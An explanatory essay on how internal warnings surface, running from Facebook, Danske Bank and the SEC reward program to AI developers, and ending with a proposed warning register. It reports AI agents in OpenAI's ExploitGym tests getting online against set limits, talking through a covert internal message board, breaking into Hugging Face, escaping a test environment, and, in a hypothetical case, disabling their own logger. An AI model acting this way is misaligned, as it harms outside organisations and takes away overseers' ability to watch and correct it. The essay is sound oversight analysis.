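Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from an internal network that much of the company's staff could read. The pages included studies by Facebook researchers of how its products affected teenagers, elections and violence in poorer countries. Haugen had written little of this material herself. As a whistleblower, she publicized the researchers' internal warnings.

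With help from lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, she filed complaints with the SEC arguing that Facebook had misled investors. She also gave documents to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. She revealed her name in a television interview on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

According to the best-known document, a 2019 slide about Facebook's Instagram, the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such issues. In the same research, Facebook had also asked about eleven other problems, including loneliness, and girls who had those problems said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. These points fairly corrected many headlines, but Facebook's researchers had still reported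 harm to a substantial number of vulnerable girls.

Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and had never attended a meeting where top executives made decisions. This did little to discredit slides that other employees had written, though it would have been a strong reply if she had been describing such meetings from memory. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that a company indifferent to harm would not have paid for the research.

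| | Wilkinson at Danske Bank | Haugen at Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | His own reports, which others could check against bank records and a public register | Tens of thousands of pages, mostly by other employees |
| **First recipients** | Senior managers in Copenhagen | For the copied files: the SEC, Congress and a newspaper |
| **Legal position** | Little protection, and a confidentiality agreement on leaving | Protection for reports to the SEC, much less certain for the press |
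| **Delay** | About four years from first report to press coverage | About four months after she left, though some of the research was two years old |
| **Consequences for the insider** | Left within months; the press named him in 2018 | Had already left; chose when to give her name |
| **Company's reply** | Accepted failure after an outside investigation | Disputed the meaning of the research and her knowledge of decisions |

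Neither case shows that staff should skip their managers. Wilkinson's reports helped end the business he had warned about, which continued for two more years but might have lasted longer without them. Haugen got publicity quickly, but that did not guarantee a remedy, and Facebook kept control of its products.

### What makes a warning more likely to surface

Much of the difference in speed came from the documents. A reporter could understand the Instagram slide without knowing anything about Haugen, but Lee's remark to Lehman's auditors was recorded only as a line in an auditor's notes and took an accountant to explain. Useful documents give their date, author and recipients, and use words an outsider can understand. Even good ones can mislead when read out of context, as the argument over "one in three" showed.

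The documents then have to reach someone outside the organization who can use them. Danske's files contained Wilkinson's reports and the auditors' confirmation from early 2014 on, but neither became public until journalists were already investigating the branch. Giving a document to a regulator doesn't necessarily make it public, because the regulator may act on it and still keep it secret. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, had many documents that nobody else could read.

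Confidentiality agreements discourage people from going public even when a court might refuse to enforce them, because someone who has just lost a salary will hesitate to test them in court. The SEC forbids companies to use such agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it, but that rule does not cover talking to a journalist or reporting a danger unrelated to investors. Exit agreements at OpenAI raised the same problem in 2024.

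The likely damage to a career matters at least as much, and it is worst for people who still need a job in the same industry. Haugen had already left, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument about exit and voice. She also chose when to give her name, which Wilkinson could not do. A reward can replace some lost income, but it usually arrives years later, if at all.

A story is much harder to dismiss when colleagues confirm it. The internal auditors' findings supported Wilkinson's account, and Haugen's files contained the work of many researchers who had reached similar conclusions. Confirmation adds very little if it isn't independent, as when five colleagues are all relying on the same worried e-mail.

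These factors have little to do with how dangerous the problem is. A minor fault can become public within weeks if a slide illustrates it vividly, while a serious one may stay hidden because the only person who understands it has signed a confidentiality agreement and needs the income.

### The SEC's reward program

Until 2010, most people who reported securities fraud could not get a reward unless the fraud had also cheated the government. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that year, requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million and the whistleblower volunteered original information that led to the case. The program covers violations of securities law, so an engineer who warns of a dangerous part can use it only if the company also misled its investors.

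National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives these figures for the fiscal years, which end on September 30:

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The SEC gave whistleblower awards to 65 people in 2026, up from 48 the year before. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency less generous than it used to be. One good year doesn't settle the matter, because a single large case can change the total. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards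 in First Quarter of 2026*. The steady fall in enforcement actions is more worrying for future whistleblowers, because awards are a share of the money those actions recover.

The odds of an award would discourage somebody deciding whether to risk a career on this program. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards to 48 people and final denials to 275. Many of those denied may have had weak claims, such as information that the agency's staff never used. But even a successful claimant can go unpaid. One whistleblower in 2025 explained complicated transactions to the investigators and saved them considerable time, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money in the case. Courts can also intervene, though slowly. *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster* (Corso, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal appeals court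 ordered the SEC to reconsider a denial that it had not adequately explained.

The rules are also meant to influence when people report. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long, and four because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It can raise an award for someone who used the company's own reporting system first.

A reward program could do most of its good by deterring executives from fraud, which award totals don't measure. The number of enforcement actions doesn't measure it reliably either, because a fall could mean less fraud or less effort to find it. The healthcare comparison suggests that rewards bring employees forward, but it covers a different law and a period before the SEC's program existed.

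### False claims and careful silence

Rewards might also encourage people to invent frauds, or to send the SEC every suspicion in the hope that one will pay. Dyck and colleagues tested a version of this in their first study. If rewards produced false accusations, the healthcare industry should have had a larger share of frivolous shareholder suits, meaning those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. Its share was smaller. But the test would miss false tips that an agency discards, because they never become shareholder suits.

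SEC figures show that bad tips are a nuisance. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, after sending over 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a recent surge in tips to artificial intelligence and expect some of the new tips to become strong cases. Paying only for successful cases gives nobody a reason to send hopeless tips, but it does not stop people from sending them. In 2025 the SEC permanently barred five people who had repeatedly filed groundless claims for awards.

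A false accusation in a newspaper can damage a company before anyone has checked it, whereas a false tip to the SEC wastes a little of an official's time or, at worst, starts a confidential investigation. The SEC pays insiders for information they bring to it, which should draw some of them away from the press.

The worry that leaks reduce candor inside companies is harder to dismiss. In October 2021, after Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety and elections. This probably made further leaks harder, but it also let fewer employees notice problems in their colleagues' research. A company that hides research from its own staff risks dividing the evidence of a danger among groups that don't see each other's work, as General Motors did with its faulty ignition switch.

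Rewards can't be the only reason employees write cautiously. General Motors trained its engineers to soften their wording in January 2008, more than two years before the SEC's reward program existed. Companies also fear lawsuits, which can expose their e-mails without any whistleblower. Nobody has measured how much franker staff would be if leaks were impossible. In the cases here, there were many candid documents and managers often failed to act on them, so an outside check might be worth a modest loss of candor.

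American law encourages some employees to go to regulators sooner than their companies would like. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who has warned only a manager can still use the older Sarbanes-Oxley protection, but it has shorter deadlines and smaller remedies. A lawyer would therefore have good reason to suggest that an employee report to the SEC before warning a manager, or at the same time.

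## Warnings inside AI developers, 2018 to 2026

In March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, warned company executives in an e-mail that the unit's test cars were often damaged in collisions and that Uber had not properly vetted or trained some of the backup drivers. Days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The e-mail became public that December, when the news site The Information quoted it.

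Miller had predicted only part of what went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone, which fits his complaint. It also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a problem Miller is not known to have raised. Uber could not have retrained its drivers in the few days between his warning and the crash, but it could have taken the cars off the road.

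OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, received a much vaguer warning before it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Some expert testers said the new version's behavior felt slightly off. The formal tests and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. ChatGPT began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI itself disclosed the testers' doubts in early May, when it wrote that the release had been the wrong call. Its account is the main evidence for what the testers said. The testers didn't name a harm, so their remark was closer to a signal than to a warning. It could still have justified another week of testing, which would have been a small burden for OpenAI.

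Later in 2025, OpenAI staff debated whether to call the police, as some employees wanted, about a user whose conversations with ChatGPT described gun violence. Company leaders decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, so OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the debate that month, citing people who knew about it. OpenAI confirmed it had closed the account and explained why it had not called the police.

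The employees argued for calling the police months before the attack, so hindsight cannot explain their view. Hindsight bias is still hard to avoid when reading about that decision, and an investigator would also need to know how many other accounts worried staff that year but led to no harm.

### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet, but they got online and communicated with each other by using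 one of OpenAI's internal services as a message board. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said |
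| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the flaws they had found |
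| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity on the internal service | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials that the agents had taken matched ones from Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |
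| July 21 | OpenAI now believed its own agents were responsible | It disclosed this to the public |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. That was more than six weeks after the team's observation, two weeks after the June alert, and less than a week after OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until a week after it ended.

None of these entries is clearly an internal warning. The June and July alerts came from software. The team in May saw something that could have supported a warning, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone on the team told a colleague it was dangerous or asked for the training to stop. Nor has it published the team's messages or the on-call staff's advice. An investigator would want the exact wording of both. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, for example, reports that the on-call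 staff "determined" that the test could continue. OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this, which leaves open whether someone more senior made the decision.

The June 27 decision is easier to defend than it looks. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so a tool that detects attacks will probably go off during the test. If the responders had already investigated dozens of harmless alerts from the same test, they had some reason to expect another. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts there were. But the responders had looked further than the alert and found that agents were leaving each other messages, which the test did not call for.

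### What the leaders did not know on July 5

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on July 5 that the message board existed, and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. At least two groups of their colleagues had already come across the board. As at General Motors, where different people knew about the stalls and the airbags, people in the company had the information but those making the decision did not. The information was closer to the decision-makers at OpenAI, where incident responders had traced the June alert to the message board only eight days earlier.

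OpenAI's leaders knew that an important service had crashed and that there were signs of a break-in, including an unauthorized account. The natural response was to find and fix the flaws, tell the company that made the software, and resume the tests. OpenAI quickly did all of this, within about two days. But the leaders did not know that agents were sharing methods with one another. Knowing this would have given them a reason to ask what the agents would try next. On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

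OpenAI's description covers only the leaders responsible for incident response, so it leaves open what the managers in charge of training the models knew. Those managers might have understood the messages better. The description also does not show that anyone withheld information. The team in May may have mentioned the message board to several people who all thought it was an odd thing for a model to do.

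The label probably made this more likely. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood even the July intrusion "primarily as a security issue." It later put more weight on misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. A security team that finds a break-in looks for the vulnerability the intruder used, while researchers who study misalignment would ask why a model given a puzzle had started breaking into systems and whether training had rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this.

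Outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine only July 7 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period excludes every signal from before the tests resumed, so OpenAI's own report is nearly the only source on May and June. The report includes facts that embarrass the company, which makes those facts more believable. But OpenAI chose which decisions to describe, and it was already facing state investigations when it published the report.

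### "Should" in one document, "could" in the other

OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. In the summary, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response," whereas the full report uses "could have" for the same signals.

"Could" means that a response was possible, which is true of almost any signal, while "should" means that the staff or the procedures they followed fell short. Quoting only the summary will make OpenAI seem to have accepted blame, and quoting only the report will make it seem to have avoided doing so.

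The wording may differ because different people drafted the two texts. Lawyers could also have softened the longer document, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week and other states had asked it to preserve documents. But a company worried about the word "should" would hardly have put it in the version that most people would read. The summary also goes further than the longer document by admitting a cause, which is more informative than either verb. In it, OpenAI wrote that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment "also contributed to this incident."

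Both sentences also begin by appealing to hindsight, which is only a partial excuse. Nobody could have been expected to foresee in May that agents would attack Hugging Face. But a team did not need to foresee the attack to see that an agent was on the internet in violation of a limit OpenAI itself had set.

### Whether an earlier alert would have helped

OpenAI already had software that could detect such behavior. The software checked for signs of trouble in the chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's newer models write out as they work. OpenAI used it for many of its largest training runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not for the tests that led to the intrusion. According to the summary, the monitoring OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

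That estimate may be too optimistic. While studying the incident, OpenAI made its monitoring software better at detecting the kinds of behavior involved. If the version it tested included those improvements, the software was tested on behavior its designers had already seen. A fairer test would use a version from early July, or an incident the designers had never studied.

Even if the estimate is right, another alert might not have changed much. Responders had already received an alert two weeks before the intrusion and correctly traced it to the agents, but they had no rule for what to do next.

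Under a rule OpenAI has since written, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule would have required a pause on June 27 if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. However, an alert about network scanning might not have qualified. The company has also promised to define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

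Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges another similar delay in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint describes a training run on September 20 in which an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI had fixed the detection problem but was still slow to respond.

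Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time he sued. On those figures, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents, while reporters and several state governments were watching the company closely. The count covers incidents, not warnings from staff, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

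OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations, and created a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*. The response does not address what staff knew in May and June. If the case goes ahead, California can demand the messages from those months.

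### Two employees' e-mails about monitoring

The clearest known warning at OpenAI came from two employees who e-mailed top executives months before the intrusion. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests needed to move forward as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The *New York Times* reported the exchange at the end of September 2026. Business Standard reprinted a short version as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next carried a longer one.

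Parts of the story are better supported than others:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Two employees e-mailed executives about poor monitoring during tests | Messages the *Times* saw |
| The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly | Unclear: either the messages or the employees' description of them |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The unnamed employees |
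| Staff asked about weaknesses in software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | Messages the *Times* saw |
| OpenAI brushed such questions aside or acted on them too slowly | Two unnamed employees |
| The company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions | Unnamed employees |

The *Times* did not publish the e-mails, so readers cannot tell how strongly the two employees made their case or whether they named a harm. The phrase "not appropriately monitored" could come from an urgent demand to stop the tests or from one line in a long message about staffing. The newspaper has also sued OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.

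According to the Business Standard article, OpenAI executives answered the employees and gave the schedule as their reason, although the headline says the company "ignored" them. Without the full reply, a reader can't tell whether the executives rejected the warning or accepted the risk. To prevent a repeat, a better reporting channel would help with warnings that nobody reads, but it wouldn't stop executives from reading a warning and putting the release date first.

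Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the *Times* that the company was committed to safety and took reports and concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety issues, had slowed some development, and was strengthening security in research and testing, but that it recognized "a need to move faster." His published reply did not confirm or deny what the executives had told the two employees.

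The two employees' warning matches the later harm unusually well. They had warned of a similar weakness months before OpenAI acknowledged the gap in its monitoring. They are not known to have predicted that agents would cooperate or attack another company, and it is unclear whether they were writing about ExploitGym. Nothing published connects them with the team that saw the message board in May, or shows that the executives knew what that team had seen.

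The *Times* found support for a wider pattern among outside security researchers. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The *Times* saw copies of those messages, which are independent evidence of how OpenAI reacted to unwelcome news, though the weakness was different and the warning came from outside the company.

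Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. It is not known whether anyone at these companies had sent similar e-mails beforehand. Reporters had the most reason to look for warnings at OpenAI because its incident was the most serious.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

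Korbak says he had been raising concerns for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, and he believes it fired him for this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement in full. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article, the three had also warned colleagues that possible new designs for AI models could speed up progress while making the systems harder to understand or control. The recipients of these warnings and their replies are not public.

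OpenAI says it dismissed the three for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out." Its security team had suspected them of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher and had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some had set their messages to the researcher to disappear, which is consistent with leaking but also with simply wanting privacy.

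The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak says his job had been to communicate with METR, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it, but gave no details and never put this in writing. Balesni says OpenAI objected that he was talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

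This evidence cannot establish whether the firings were retaliation. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI may have found something it cannot describe without revealing the secrets it was trying to protect. Nearly all the public information comes from the people who were fired or from OpenAI. It would help to know the exact policy, what each person sent, and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way for similar conduct, but nobody has published any of that.

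The dismissals can discourage warnings whatever the reason for them. OpenAI employees who see three safety researchers dismissed, and can't find out why, have to guess what they are allowed to say. Many will hold back even warnings that are allowed. If OpenAI had explained the dismissals precisely, staff would have known what they could still safely say, and to whom.

On October 8 the three fired employees published a letter asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep working with outside reviewers, and protect open discussion. Accounts differ on the recipient. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says it was addressed to the company's safety leadership, while The Indian Express names the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation and oversees safety. Within days, OpenAI said publicly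 that it agreed with the recommendations.

### A warning that stopped a release

At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October.

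The recipients of this internal warning acted on it, at considerable cost. The account of the decision comes from OpenAI's own statement, but the details of the tests come from press reports because OpenAI has not published the results. It is also unclear who reported the results to whom, how long the company took to decide, and whether anyone argued for going ahead.

The researchers had several advantages over the two employees whose e-mails the *Times* saw. They had test results for a particular model, so the executives could not easily treat the problem as a general worry about procedures. They also raised it before a release that somebody had to approve, so waiting was simple, whereas in June someone would have had to interrupt a test that was already running. Finally, the executives had just seen what happened when agents got out of bounds. OpenAI had announced the week before that it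 was pausing training of its most advanced models, and a public failure of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been far more damaging in October than in the spring.

Nobody can show that the decision prevented a disaster, since GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused no trouble. Warnings that people heed seldom become public, but this one did because the press was already watching OpenAI closely and the company had to explain what had happened to a model it had planned to release.

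Also, holding back a release protects people only from what customers might do with a model or what the model might do while working for them. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never going to be released, so someone would have had to stop the test to prevent the intrusion.

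## Keeping a register of safety warnings inside an AI developer

OpenAI's researchers raised their concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a release that somebody had to approve, so they were likely to get a decision. Most warnings come when no decision is scheduled, and a warning register is a way to schedule one. It records each warning and its date, who has to answer it, what that person decided, and why.

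A hypothetical company is training an AI agent to repair customers' software. It pays contractors to read transcripts of the agent's test runs. On March 3, one of them writes in a team chat, "Third run this week where it turned off the logger before starting. If it does that at a customer's, we won't know what it changed." The logger records the agent's actions. A colleague replies with a shrugging emoji, and the conversation moves on.

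### From a chat message to a closed entry

The company should accept a warning by any route, including a chat message, a remark in a meeting, or an e-mail to the wrong person. Whoever receives the warning should enter it in the register, because the person who raised it, such as a contractor, may never have heard of the register. NASA's managers turned down requests for pictures of *Columbia* partly because the requests had come through the wrong channels.

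The entry begins with the contractor's original words. A manager might summarize them as "intermittent logging issue," which leaves out the customer. If a message contains several warnings, each gets its own entry, so that nobody overlooks one in the middle of a list, the way Lehman's auditors overlooked Matthew Lee's remark about Repo 105.

The register's keeper, an employee outside the research and product teams, then looks for earlier signals of the same problem and links them to the entry. She searches by what happened, since another team may have filed the same problem under a different component. There are too many automated alerts to give each its own entry, so they stay in their own system, where she can search them. But an employee who sees a model break a limit the company set should make an entry, even without a particular harm in mind. This rule would have covered what an OpenAI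 team saw in late May.

Next, the keeper names an owner for the warning and sets a deadline. The owner is a single person with the authority to change whatever the warning is about. The deadline depends on how soon the harm could happen. It might be an hour for a test that is already running, two days for a product due to launch in two weeks, and a month for a slow problem such as a shortage of trained reviewers.

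By the deadline, the owner writes down a decision and the reasons for it. The owner can make changes, study the problem, do both, or accept the risk. An owner who thinks the warning is mistaken has to explain why. An owner who chooses to study the problem sets an end date for the study and writes down what will happen if the results are inconclusive.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the software sends the entry to the owner's superior, and then to the board committee that oversees safety. This has to happen automatically, because a junior employee will hesitate to report a boss for being late. The owner can ask for more time, but someone else has to grant it and give a reason.

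The keeper then tells the contractor what the owner decided and why, because the contractor is well placed to notice if the owner has answered the wrong question. The keeper closes the entry only when someone outside the owner's team has seen evidence that the problem is gone. A promise to fix it isn't enough, as the stalled audit recommendation at Barings showed.

The finished entry could look like this:

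| Field | Entry 212 |
|---|---|
| Opened | March 3, 4:10 p.m. |
| Original words | "Third run this week where it turned off the logger before starting. If it does that at a customer's, we won't know what it changed." |
| Source and route | Contractor who reads transcripts, in a team chat; only the keeper has his name |
| Possible harm | The agent damages a customer's software and leaves no record; launch planned for March 17 |
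| Linked signals | Alerts about missing logs on January 14 and 22, both closed as software glitches |
| Owner and deadline | Head of agent testing; noon on March 5 |
| Measure until then | No access to customers' systems |
| Decision | March 5: keep a second log that the agent cannot reach, find the cause, and move the launch to March 31 |
| Reasons | It happened in 3 of 600 runs and nobody knows why; two weeks' delay costs less than damage nobody can trace |
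| Escalation | None, because the owner met the deadline |
| Reply to the contractor | March 6. He answered that the spreadsheet version of the agent had the same logger; opened as entry 219 |
| Evidence for closing | Training had rewarded speed, and runs were faster without the logger. After retraining, the agent left it on in 2,000 new runs. A security engineer checked the second log |
| Closed | March 27; reopen if any log goes missing |

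The number of new runs matters. If the agent turned off the logger in 1 run out of 200, as the first 600 runs suggest, and the retraining did nothing, 200 new runs would still all be clean 37 percent of the time. For 2,000 new runs, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. However, the estimate of 1 in 200 is weak because it is based on only three cases. If the true rate was only 1 in 1,000, all 2,000 runs would be clean about 14 percent of the time, again with no effect from retraining. An agent may also behave better when it recognizes a test. The entry therefore includes a condition for reopening it.

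### Anonymous or named

A signed warning is easier to investigate because investigators can ask the person what they saw. But some people will give a warning only anonymously, so a register should accept both kinds. An anonymous warning that identifies a particular test run is more useful than a signed one that expresses general unease.

A company that promises anonymity may find it hard to provide. If only four people saw a test, leaving out the name of the one who objected protects that person very little. AIWI, an organization that supports insiders at AI companies, lists a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks by comparing news articles with staff messages and documents to find out who had had access to the leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for comment. The case concerned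 leaks to the press, but employees who submit internal warnings may well assume that the same tool could identify them.

American aviation has a reporting system that falls between naming people and leaving them anonymous. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the information to other airlines, according to NASA (2021). That December, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to the same airport, killing all 92 people aboard. In 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023.

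Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which neither employs nor licenses most of them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts can telephone the sender to clarify a report. They then remove anything that would identify the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name and the date as proof of submission, and destroy the original.

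That proof can protect a pilot from penalties. The FAA does not seek these reports for use in enforcement. If it learns by other means that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine him or suspend his license, provided that the violation was inadvertent and he reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

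An AI developer can copy only part of this. Its researchers hold no license that a regulator could agree not to suspend, and they are most likely to fear their own employer. The company could let the register's keeper know who gave a warning without telling the owner, as in entry 212. It could also promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. But it should not destroy the original warning, because a later investigator will need the exact words and a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records.

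### How many registers, and who reads them

Harassment complaints and warnings about a model need different handling, and few people would report harassment to a list that the whole research staff can search. But security, model behavior and product safety should share one register. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." If employees have to choose a category before reporting something new, they may choose the wrong one, and the right team won't see the report. NASA's analysts avoid a similar problem by combining reports about the same event into one record.

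A company can have several ways to report a danger as long as every report goes into one list. As many technical staff as practical should be able to search that list, since any of them may recognize a problem from their own work. They don't need to see names, or details of a security flaw that an attacker could use. NASA even lets the public search its anonymized records.

Wide access to the register makes leaks more likely, and a developer will worry about leaks to competitors as well as reporters. Facebook restricted some of its internal discussion groups after Frances Haugen's disclosures for similar reasons. A reasonable compromise is to show everyone a short description of each warning and the decision on it, and let people ask the register's keeper for the rest. The keeper should log these requests, because an entry that several teams ask about probably deserves another look.

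### Who may stop a test or a launch

Whoever is on duty should have the authority to stop a test. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs $50,000 and letting an escaped agent continue would cost $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent has escaped is more than 1 in 400. The person on duty at 3 a.m. can make that judgment but may not be able to reach a vice president in time.

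Restarting a test should be harder than pausing it. Someone other than the test's owner should approve the restart in writing after reading the linked entries, because the owner has a schedule to keep. False alarms will still be disruptive if they happen every week, so the keeper should record how many pauses were unnecessary. If nearly all of them were, the company should improve the alarm rather than encourage responders to ignore it.

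A launch can usually wait for senior managers to review warnings, so the person who approves it should receive a list of every open warning about the product and sign that list along with the approval. At Boeing, the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. An employee who gives a warning should get a written answer before the launch, but not a veto, because one mistaken person could then block a product indefinitely.

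### Lawyers, and what people are willing to write

In the United States, attorney-client privilege often lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court if their purpose was to get legal advice. The privilege protects the communications but not the facts in them, so copying a lawyer on entry 212 would not hide the fact that the agent had turned off its logger.

Sending every warning through lawyers can also make the register less useful. To keep legal privilege, a company has to limit who sees the document, which may exclude the engineer who remembers the January alerts. The facts, the decision and the reasons should go in the ordinary register. The owner can ask for advice about liability in a separate memo.

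Company lawyers also have a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through the legal team that would have to defend the company. OpenAI's current policy directs people who want to escalate a safety concern to its Compliance team. Some conflict remains because, as AIWI notes, the people who handle reports must still act in the company's interest. AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to consult an independent lawyer first.

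Managers may fear that a full register will give plaintiffs a list of everything the company knew. They have some reason to, since the same fear led General Motors to advise its engineers on wording. But the best available evidence suggests that companies whose staff report more problems internally do not face more lawsuits.

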